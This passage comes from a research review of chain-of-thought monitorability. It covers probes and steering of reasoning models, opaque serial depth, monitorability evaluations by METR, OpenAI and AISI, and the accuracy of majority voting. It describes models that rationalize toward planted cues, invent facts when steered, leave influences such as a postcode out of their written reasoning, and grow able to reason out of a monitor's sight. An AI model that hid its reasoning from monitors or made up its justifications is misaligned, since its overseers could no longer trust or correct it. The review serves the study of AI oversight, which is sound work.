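Many of the steered texts were incoherent. In a random sample of 200, a judge model classified 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. This suggests that steering often damaged the reasoning as well as changing the answer.

### Tool calls in reasoning models

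Cox and colleagues had much less success with gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer as they write.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found stronger effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool. A probe applied before the first word of reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test cases. Its performance dropped early in the reasoning and recovered by the end.

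At the strongest setting, steering flipped 26% to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions and 11% to 79% of GLM's, depending on the test cases and whether it pushed towards or away from a tool call. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music. The steered model set the volume to 100, as if that would play the song.

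Two judge models compared the steered and unsteered reasoning. When steering pushed Qwen3-4B towards a call on one set of test cases, the judges gave the same classification to 58 of the flips. In 53 of those, the reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user intentions. In the other five, it acknowledged a constraint and then dismissed it on weak grounds.

The high AUC may partly reflect how obvious the right choice was. If none of the tools fits the request, a probe could, without detecting any decision, predict that the model will not call one. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies a model that can act or abstain, tests for this by comparing the probe with a classifier given only text. The text classifier had an AUC of 0.63. The probe's AUC was only 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning but 0.98 at the end, which suggests that the decision formed late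 in that setting.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final choices of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b at successive points in the models' longer reasoning. They used three methods: applying a probe to the model's activations, cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer, and asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict the choice from the text so far. Gemini could reply "N/A" if the reasoning had not yet indicated an answer. Probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the researchers used an attention probe, which learns how to weight and combine the activations of many tokens.

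On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning, where a value near zero means they rose together. For R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

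They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but its text doesn't reveal this. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 began to reason, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Within the R1 family, the answer was generally readable earlier in larger models.

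Some of R1's expressions of doubt seem to reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of its 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% in the rest. The paper's summary overstates this difference by claiming that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading.

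The later text also added little accuracy on easy questions. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. But the text could still be accurate despite the monitor's lag, since the model can compare the options correctly in its reasoning before stating which one it favours.

### A leaning and a commitment

An answer that a probe can read early may be only a leaning that later reasoning could overturn. It is a commitment if later reasoning no longer changes it. In the anachronism results, the probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half of them in every model. Cox and colleagues therefore describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that it is open to revision.

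Reasoning can also overturn a leaning without outside interference. In one example from *Reasoning Theater*, R1 was given a question about Python 3, and the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that assumed Python 2. At step 38, R1's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and its answer changed. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes other cases, without any planted cue, in which the reasoning mentions the decisive premise but does not override the early answer when it should.

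In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning and recorded the answer's probability, to find when the answer stops changing. They call the sentence where this probability rises most the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, that rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Before the boundary, the model often gave an answer with fairly high probability (0.69 on average) and later changed it. Gemma 4 26B reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

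Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers on either side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the earlier numbers and removed the later text, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the later numbers and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer in 95%. But changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. So the original reasoning stopped affecting the answer at the boundary, but different text after that point can still change it. They also excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning, so their results provide little evidence about answers settled before the reasoning begins.

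A probe's reading can also differ from the answer the model would give if forced to stop reasoning. In the arithmetic tasks of *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes could read the carried digits at the prompt, but the model's forced answer usually became reliably correct only near the end of the reasoning. The paper recommends checking probe readings against forced answers, the persistence of those answers, and the effects of interventions.

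### What the probe is reading

Suppose a model is solving a puzzle about who took a book, and it is about to write "Anna", a suspect it will later rule out. Its activations must already contain the information needed to write "Anna", so a probe meant to detect the final answer could detect that name instead.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this by training separate probes for the next option mentioned and the final answer at the same points in the text. On synthetic puzzles, just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, the probes identified that candidate from the model's activations 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. The pattern reversed for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where the final-answer probe beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the next-option probe. The model, task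 and type of probe all differed, so the researchers could not say what caused the reversal.

A probe may correctly detect information that the model does not use. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models questions with a cue suggesting one of the options, and trained probes to recover that option. At the end of the reasoning, the probes could recover it even in responses where the model had rejected the suggestion. A separate probe predicted, before any reasoning, whether the cue would change the answer, with an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.82.

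Removing the information is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports deleting the direction associated with the answer token from the activations. In one 32-billion-parameter model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on one task. Given such a large effect, the direction probably mattered, but the deletion may have interfered with writing the answer rather than with an earlier decision.

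A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the direction that best predicts an answer may not be the best for steering (*On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, 2026). When Han and colleagues tried to steer the answer at the point where the model writes it, none of 400 answers changed. They treated this as a failure of the method and drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information.

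### Reasoning worked backwards from a suggested answer

An attribution graph traces in more detail how a model uses information. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a simplified replacement for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million concept-like features. The graph shows which features strengthened or weakened others as the replacement produced a particular word. Because the graph describes the replacement, the researchers tested its predictions by suppressing the same features in the original model.

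In one prompt, Claude had to calculate the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude cannot calculate this cosine directly. The graph indicated that it divided the suggested 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning arrived at the new one.

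Two other prompts gave different results. When the calculation required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Claude computing the square root of 64, and changing the suggested answer did not change its final answer. When Claude had to find the cosine without a suggested answer, it claimed to use a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed only a guess.

An editing test might well miss the backward reasoning, because changing the written 0.8 would probably change the final answer. But these are a few chosen examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the graphs do not show why Claude attended to the suggestion.

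### Steering outside the model's normal states

Interventions can produce activations that ordinary text never would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive on normal inputs but that an intervention can switch on. A steered answer could therefore come from a mechanism that normally plays no part in the decision. Cox and colleagues' models increasingly produced text without a readable answer at high steering strengths, which is a plainer sign of abnormal states.

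Controls that use random or unrelated directions help rule out general damage, but they would not reveal a hidden pathway that only the probe's direction activates. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a more direct check, in which the altered activations stayed within the normal variation between prompts. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes moving activations along the curved set of states that the model normally occupies instead of in a straight line.

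Han and colleagues used states that the model had produced itself, although the states were not natural at the point where they were inserted. Just before the model named one candidate, they replaced its internal state with the one from just before it named another. The next name changed to the second candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the inserted state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases.

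None of these controls shows when the model made its decision. Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues both derived their steering directions from the model's state before it reasoned, but they kept steering while the model wrote, so some of the flips may come from steering the final choice directly. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering before the answer, which would remove that effect. To test whether the early state determines the answer, researchers would have to change only that state and then let the model reason without further steering.

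## Tests of what models can do without written reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, probes could often decode R1's answers to recall questions before it wrote anything, but they could decode its answers to hard science questions only as it reasoned. One explanation is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to write something down. If so, solving a sufficiently hard task should leave traces of the reasoning in the text, even if a model's explanations of easy answers are unreliable.

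### The necessity argument

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which passes each token up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use results from the layers below it, but a result from a late layer can reach an early one only through the text, when the model writes a token and the network reads it at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can hold must therefore go through the text.

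The limit applies only to steps that have to happen in order. Suppose a model is given a table in which each entry names the next one to look up. A person would reach the 200th entry by making 200 lookups one after another. Checking 200 names against a list also takes 200 lookups, but a network can do those at the same time.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, makes the argument in this form. It also claims that people can by default understand the written reasoning a model needs. Models first learn to predict human writing, so they tend to use words the way people do.

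Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from propensity, a model's habit of writing out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. R1 showed propensity when it went through the four options three times on a question it could already answer. Training could remove such a habit without hurting performance. The necessity argument also doesn't cover the second version of the loan example, because refusing everyone from one postcode takes very little computation.

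### How much computation fits between tokens

Counting layers gives only a rough idea of the limit, since one layer can contain many operations. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break a network into simple operations on at most two numbers each. They then count the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next, which they call the opaque serial depth. The depth of a function $f$ is

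$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

where $C$ stands for any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ for any path through that circuit.

In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function (two steps). Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights simultaneously (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps) and applies the function (one step). The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way (three steps). The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

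Brown-Cohen and colleagues treated every written token as readable and calculated that Google's Gemma 3 models have a depth of at most 4,490 with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion. The larger model's upper bound is only 2.6 times the smaller one's, and doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to it. Other designs behave very differently. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps and $D$ the size of the internal state.

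| Design | How results move without being written | Depth grows roughly with |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Only to higher layers | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | Also from each token to the next within a layer | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Hidden-state reasoning | The final internal state goes back in as the next input | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Unreadable long-term memory | Stored states carry over between queries | No fixed limit |

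With 1,000 hidden reasoning steps, the third design has roughly 1,000 times the depth of the same transformer writing ordinary text.

The result depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, produces text by revising it over up to 48 steps. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the upper limit on its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret what passes between the steps, but only 1.1 times if they can.

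*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixed rules for when a written token counts as readable, to leave less room for judgement. The model must have learned the token's meaning from human-understandable data in pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers must not have added new kinds of output or made the model read its tokens as some other kind of data. Under these rules, opaque serial depth in open-weight models has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. But the rules ignore ordinary later training by design, so reinforcement learning could make a model's reasoning illegible without changing its measured depth.

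### Where the argument can fail

We can't tell from these depth figures which tasks fit inside 11,662 steps. A task may also need fewer consecutive steps than it seems to. In the trail example, a network could work out where two lookups lead from every entry, then four, then eight, and reach the 200th entry in about eight rounds. The model may also have memorised the answer. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models learn to do more internally.

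A model may also need to write out some of its reasoning but leave out other parts. When assessing a loan, for example, it might have to write out a long calculation of the applicant's income, yet also take account of the postcode without mentioning it. The answer would depend on the written calculation, but a reader checking the text for bias would see no sign that the postcode had played a part.

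The words in a model's written reasoning may also stop meaning what they appear to mean. Reinforcement learning on final answers rewards text that helps the model reach the right answer, whether or not a person can follow it. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, which was a mild case because a bilingual reader could still follow the text. Korbak and colleagues warn that much more training of this kind could move the text further from ordinary language.

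### Cues that take work to use

A model has no need to write about a simple planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, in order to use it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore tested harder ones. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. After reproducing Anthropic's earlier result on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers changed the design:

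1. They chose mathematics problems with whole-number answers and no options to guess from, and kept those that the model got wrong in all ten attempts.
2. They wrote 131 cues, from trivial to complex. In one, an email says that the answer is 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta.
3. They measured how often the model could work out each cue's answer without writing any reasoning.
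4. They kept the cues that the model could solve at least 95% of the time with reasoning, and added them to the problems.

A model that now got the problem right had almost certainly used the cue. METR classed a cue as trivial if the model solved it at least 99% of the time without reasoning, and as requiring reasoning if the model solved it at most 1% of the time without reasoning. The three cues METR took from Anthropic's test were trivial for every model.

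The results depended on what METR required of the reasoning. When the reasoning had to acknowledge the cue, the models often failed, even on complex cues. A looser standard also accepted reasoning that showed every major step of working out the cue. In METR's invented example, the cue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a model might write that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7. This misstates where the numbers came from but shows the whole calculation, so it meets the looser standard.

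By that standard, METR found only three plausible failures among 21,272 responses to cues that required reasoning. The number is low partly because of how the cues were selected, since a model that needs written reasoning to solve a cue has to write something useful. The experiment also showed that the models wrote this reasoning in ordinary, readable language. Failures were almost as rare for cues that the models could solve up to 70% of the time without writing, which suggests that the models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't always need to.

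METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the original prompt, and asked it to detect whether the response had used a cue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that had used a cue and 96.2% of those that had not. Even for trivial cues, it detected 99% of the responses that had used one.

If 100 responses in 10,000 relied on a cue, this detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one flag in five would be right. The test may also have been easier than real monitoring. The responses that used cues came from problems the model could never solve alone, while the others came from problems it had solved at least once. A detector could therefore do well just by identifying reasoning that contained no real solution.

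The models also ignored many of the cues by default, so METR used an unusual prompt that made them rely on the cues. This prompt may also have made them mention the cues more often. The findings still held when the researchers made modest attempts to get the models to obscure their reasoning.

### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

METR's detector had to predict one fact about how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) extends this to many kinds of behaviour. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

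- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the prompt or environment, and the monitor looks in the reasoning for evidence that this changed the model's behaviour.
- **Process.** Experts list the possible ways to solve a task, such as the theorems that could prove a result, and the monitor identifies which one the model used.
- **Outcome property.** The researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor tries to predict it.

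OpenAI scores a monitor with g-mean², the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released most of the data, along with a filter for cases where the measured effect of an intervention is mostly noise. Planted-cue tests have the same problem when answers change by chance.

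In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the reasoning than with actions and final outputs alone. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, a task that tests whether reasoning about sycophancy is visible, and FACE-Eval gave a similar result for answers adapted to the user's preferences. Agreeing with a user takes little computation, so the necessity argument gives no reason to expect sycophancy to show up in the written reasoning.

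OpenAI also tested the effect of model size. It trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned for longer could usually nearly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of capability from using the smaller model a "monitorability tax".

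The necessity argument implies this result if a larger network does more computation per token. But the small model also wrote more, which gave the monitor more to read. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the medium-sized models noticeably departed from the pattern of the others.

Reinforcement learning did little to reduce monitorability in these tests. Over two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then stayed about level. OpenAI cautioned that much larger runs could still reduce it.

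### Growing ability without text

Eleven months later, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) were less optimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect monitorability. They used two proxies for monitorability instead of measuring it directly. The first was a model's capability without a chain of thought, and the second was controllability, a model's ability to control what its chain of thought looks like.

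The first proxy improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A model that gives every actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and doubling those probabilities lowers the perplexity to 4. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress across AI companies. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning.

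If this relationship holds, the timing of OpenAI's perplexity gains matters. thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Much of the progress in the first period came from reasoning training, which works through the written reasoning. However, perplexity is an awkward measure because it leaves out everything after pretraining and is hard to compare across models that divide text into tokens differently. Newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways, so a correlation across releases can't isolate the effect of perplexity.

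Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could raise the second proxy, controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought and that additional training after pretraining made them worse at it. The newer result suggests that the effect depends on the kind of training.

Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning when allowed to. Skill at doing mathematics without written reasoning may not carry over to the planning and decisions that a monitor looks for.

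The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, tracks several of the properties that make monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

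Astra had already caused an argument in September 2026, when safety researchers said that it seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). It is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some layers more than once per token and so adds depth. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as replying that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

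The factor of two and the jump from 6 minutes to 40 are on scales that aren't comparable, and minutes of human effort need not be consecutive steps. Still, if OpenAI's figure is right, much of the gain probably came from better use of the available depth. The necessity argument implies a limit on silent computation, but models could have been far below it, in which case they can keep improving without any change of design.

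### How much an observer needs to know

OpenAI's researchers do not think that reasoning has to be fully faithful to be useful. An observer checking whether a model cheated on a coding task needs evidence of the cheating, but not an account of how the model read the code. METR likewise asks whether the reasoning text contains enough information for monitoring in practice, and treats it as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. Zaman and Srivastava provide some support for this view, finding that in some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed a planted-cue test counted as faithful on other measures.

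A contrary argument comes from interpretability, the study of models' internal computation. A model makes a full pass through its network to produce each token, and that pass may compute far more than the token can record. The most worrying case is a model that works out something harmful, before or during its written reasoning, without describing it. Today's models are bad at this, but they are improving so quickly that this offers little reassurance. On this view, developers should plan for a time when the written reasoning is no longer informative, and put more effort into reading internal states directly.

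OpenAI and the critics disagree mainly about how much to rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning, and for how long. The critics accept that such monitoring is useful now, and OpenAI regards it as a complement to interpretability, not a replacement. METR's results and OpenAI's 2025 evaluations support relying on it, at least for that year's models. OpenAI's later study and AISI's tests support the critics' forecast, since both found that models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

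Internal methods cannot yet replace reading a model's written reasoning. A probe meant to detect a model's final answer can instead detect the words it is about to write, and attribution graphs leave most prompts unexplained. Developers may be able to slow the decline in how informative written reasoning is. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report training that made degraded reasoning more informative again.

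A monitor can make useful predictions from a model's reasoning and still miss what influenced the model's decisions, a limit that does not depend on future models. In the first version of the loan example, a monitor could predict every refusal from the reasoning without detecting the postcode's influence. A high score for predicting one property is no evidence that the monitor can predict another, and researchers can score it only on properties they have thought to test.

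## When voting over samples improves accuracy

For questions that have a correct answer, voting improves accuracy only when that answer is the model's most probable one, because a large enough vote returns the most probable answer whether or not it is correct. How much voting helps overall depends on how many questions meet this condition and how many samples the vote needs.

### How quickly a vote settles

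Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $p_1$ and the wrong answers with probabilities $p_2, \dots, p_K$. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes gets closer to its probability. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, calculated how fast this decides the vote. If the right answer is the most probable one, a vote over $N$ samples satisfies

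$$\Pr(\text{vote is right}) \ge 1 - \sum_{k=2}^{K} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

and if some wrong answer $k$ is more probable than the right one,

$$\Pr(\text{vote is right}) \le e^{-N(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{p_1})^2}$$

The proof compares the right answer with one rival at a time. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the right answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The rival can tie or win only if the total score $D$ is zero or less. For any positive number $t$, the quantity $e^{-tD}$ is at least 1 whenever that happens and is never negative, so its average is at least as large as the probability that $D \le 0$. Because the samples are independent, the average over $N$ samples is the average for one sample raised to the power $N$. For one sample it is

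$$p_1 e^{-t} + p_k e^{t} + 1 - p_1 - p_k$$

The best choice of $t$ reduces this to $1 - (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_k})^2$, which gives the exponential. Summing over all the rivals gives the first bound.

Suppose the right answer to a question has probability 0.4 and six wrong answers have probability 0.1 each. Then $(\sqrt{0.4} - \sqrt{0.1})^2 = 0.1$, so a vote over 60 samples is right with probability at least $1 - 6e^{-6}$, or about 0.985. The true probability is over 0.998. A single sample is wrong 60% of the time, but the vote is usually right because the errors are split among six answers.

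If the right answer still has probability 0.4 but one wrong answer has probability 0.5, the exponent is much smaller, at about 0.0056 per sample. The upper bound on success is then 0.72 with 60 samples and 0.004 with 1,000. The actual chance that the vote is right falls from 40% with one sample to about 21% with 60 and about 1% with 500. Single-sample accuracy is the same on both questions, so a user can't predict from it whether voting will help. That depends on how probable the leading wrong answer is.

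### Independent samples with shared errors

The proof relies on the samples being independent only in the sense that, for a fixed model and prompt, the answer in one sample does not influence the answer in the next. A misconception in the training data, an ambiguous phrase or a planted cue can still make a wrong answer more probable in every sample, because all the samples come from the same model and prompt.

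Two models can each get 70% of test questions right with one sample per question and still benefit differently from voting. If the first model has a 70% chance of being right on every question, a vote over 41 samples raises its accuracy above 99%. If the second always gets the same 70% of the questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest, voting leaves its accuracy at 70%. The samples for any one question are independent in both cases, but the second model's extra samples add no information because they all repeat the same answer.

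The order of the options in a multiple-choice question is another influence that samples share. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions from GPT-4.1 and its smaller version GPT-4.1 mini, with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. The smaller model's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and the larger model's on 56%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread. Voting with the options in one fixed order can't reveal such a preference. Shuffling the options between samples would at least stop the preference from favouring the same answer in every sample.

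### The original gains and later ones

Voting produced large improvements when Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 56.5% of the GSM8K word problems with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. Voting raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 59.5% to 82.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems. It helped much less when a model rarely found the right answer. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, and stayed at 0% on a task that required joining the last letters of four words.

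These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later models solve most such problems in one attempt. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested voting on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. With voting, Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, using about 20 times as many tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, using about 15 times as many tokens.

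Loo concludes that sampling many times is wasteful on problems a model already solves reliably. That is reasonable for everyday use, but Pro's small gain in accuracy removed four-fifths of its remaining errors, which could justify the extra samples where mistakes have serious consequences. Loo's suggestion that extra samples can make a strong model worse has little support. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 samples, but the test used only 250 questions, so one question changes accuracy by 0.4 points. Loo also had another model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, and that model may have caused the fall.

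Gains also seem small in multi-step tasks, where *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports at most 2 points from voting over agent runs.

### Losing on most questions and gaining overall

On harder questions, a small model often favours a wrong answer, and voting can then make it less accurate. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, two small models from 2024 that had no training in long reasoning. The study drew 64 samples from each model on each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, then compared the chance that one sample is right with the chance that a vote over 64 samples is right. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

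Voting still raised overall accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Losses were more common than gains but usually smaller. When the right answer is not the most probable one, its probability is below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 percentage points. The drop is often much smaller, since accuracy on a question the model gets right 5% of the time can fall by only 5 points. When the right answer is the most probable of four options, its probability can be just above 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while the largest gains were 66 and 70.

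Someone who cares only about the total score would therefore still have done slightly better by voting. But the benefit was not dependable, since Qwen scored 31.8% with or without voting on the 151 questions that Bahuguna set aside to test the hypotheses. Llama's results are weaker evidence about voting in general, because its single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

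### What reasoning does to the errors

Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, but whether voting helps also depends on whether the remaining mistakes are the same across samples. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in size and training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which let users switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The study also includes two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models without reasoning training. With each Qwen3 model counted once per mode, eight models each answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 samples.

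Althoubi measured how far errors coincide with a collision index. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

The index is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong. The index is 0 if all six give different answers and 1 if they all give the same answer. If four give the same answer and the other two give answers that differ from it and from each other, the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. Althoubi averaged the index over all problems with at least two wrong samples.

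The table gives the index with reasoning on and off. It also gives the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, which Althoubi calls the danger zone. AMC is an easier American contest than AIME, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

| Problems and model | Collision index, on / off | Danger zone, on / off |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 0.51 / 0.38 | 3.4% / 11.4% |
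| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 0.49 / 0.30 | 3.0% / 11.8% |
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 0.26 / 0.14 | 17.0% / 79.8% |
| AIME, Qwen3-32B | 0.19 / 0.10 | 13.9% / 78.7% |
| AMC, Qwen3-8B | 0.25 / 0.22 | 6.0% / 30.5% |
| AMC, Qwen3-32B | 0.59 / 0.16 | 4.8% / 31.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 0.77 / 0.65 | 33.9% / 47.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 0.74 / 0.61 | 27.3% / 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | 0.75 / 0.60 | 15.0% / 21.4% |
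| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 0.77 / 0.59 | 11.4% / 18.6% |

Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons. Four of the ten differences could each be chance on their own, so the main evidence is that the index rose every time. The model also gets different problems wrong with and without reasoning, which could have produced the pattern. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index rose in nine comparisons, and the tenth had too few such problems.

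Althoubi also points out that Qwen3-8B gave 339 distinct answers across MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without it. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer distinct answers even if its mistakes are just as scattered.

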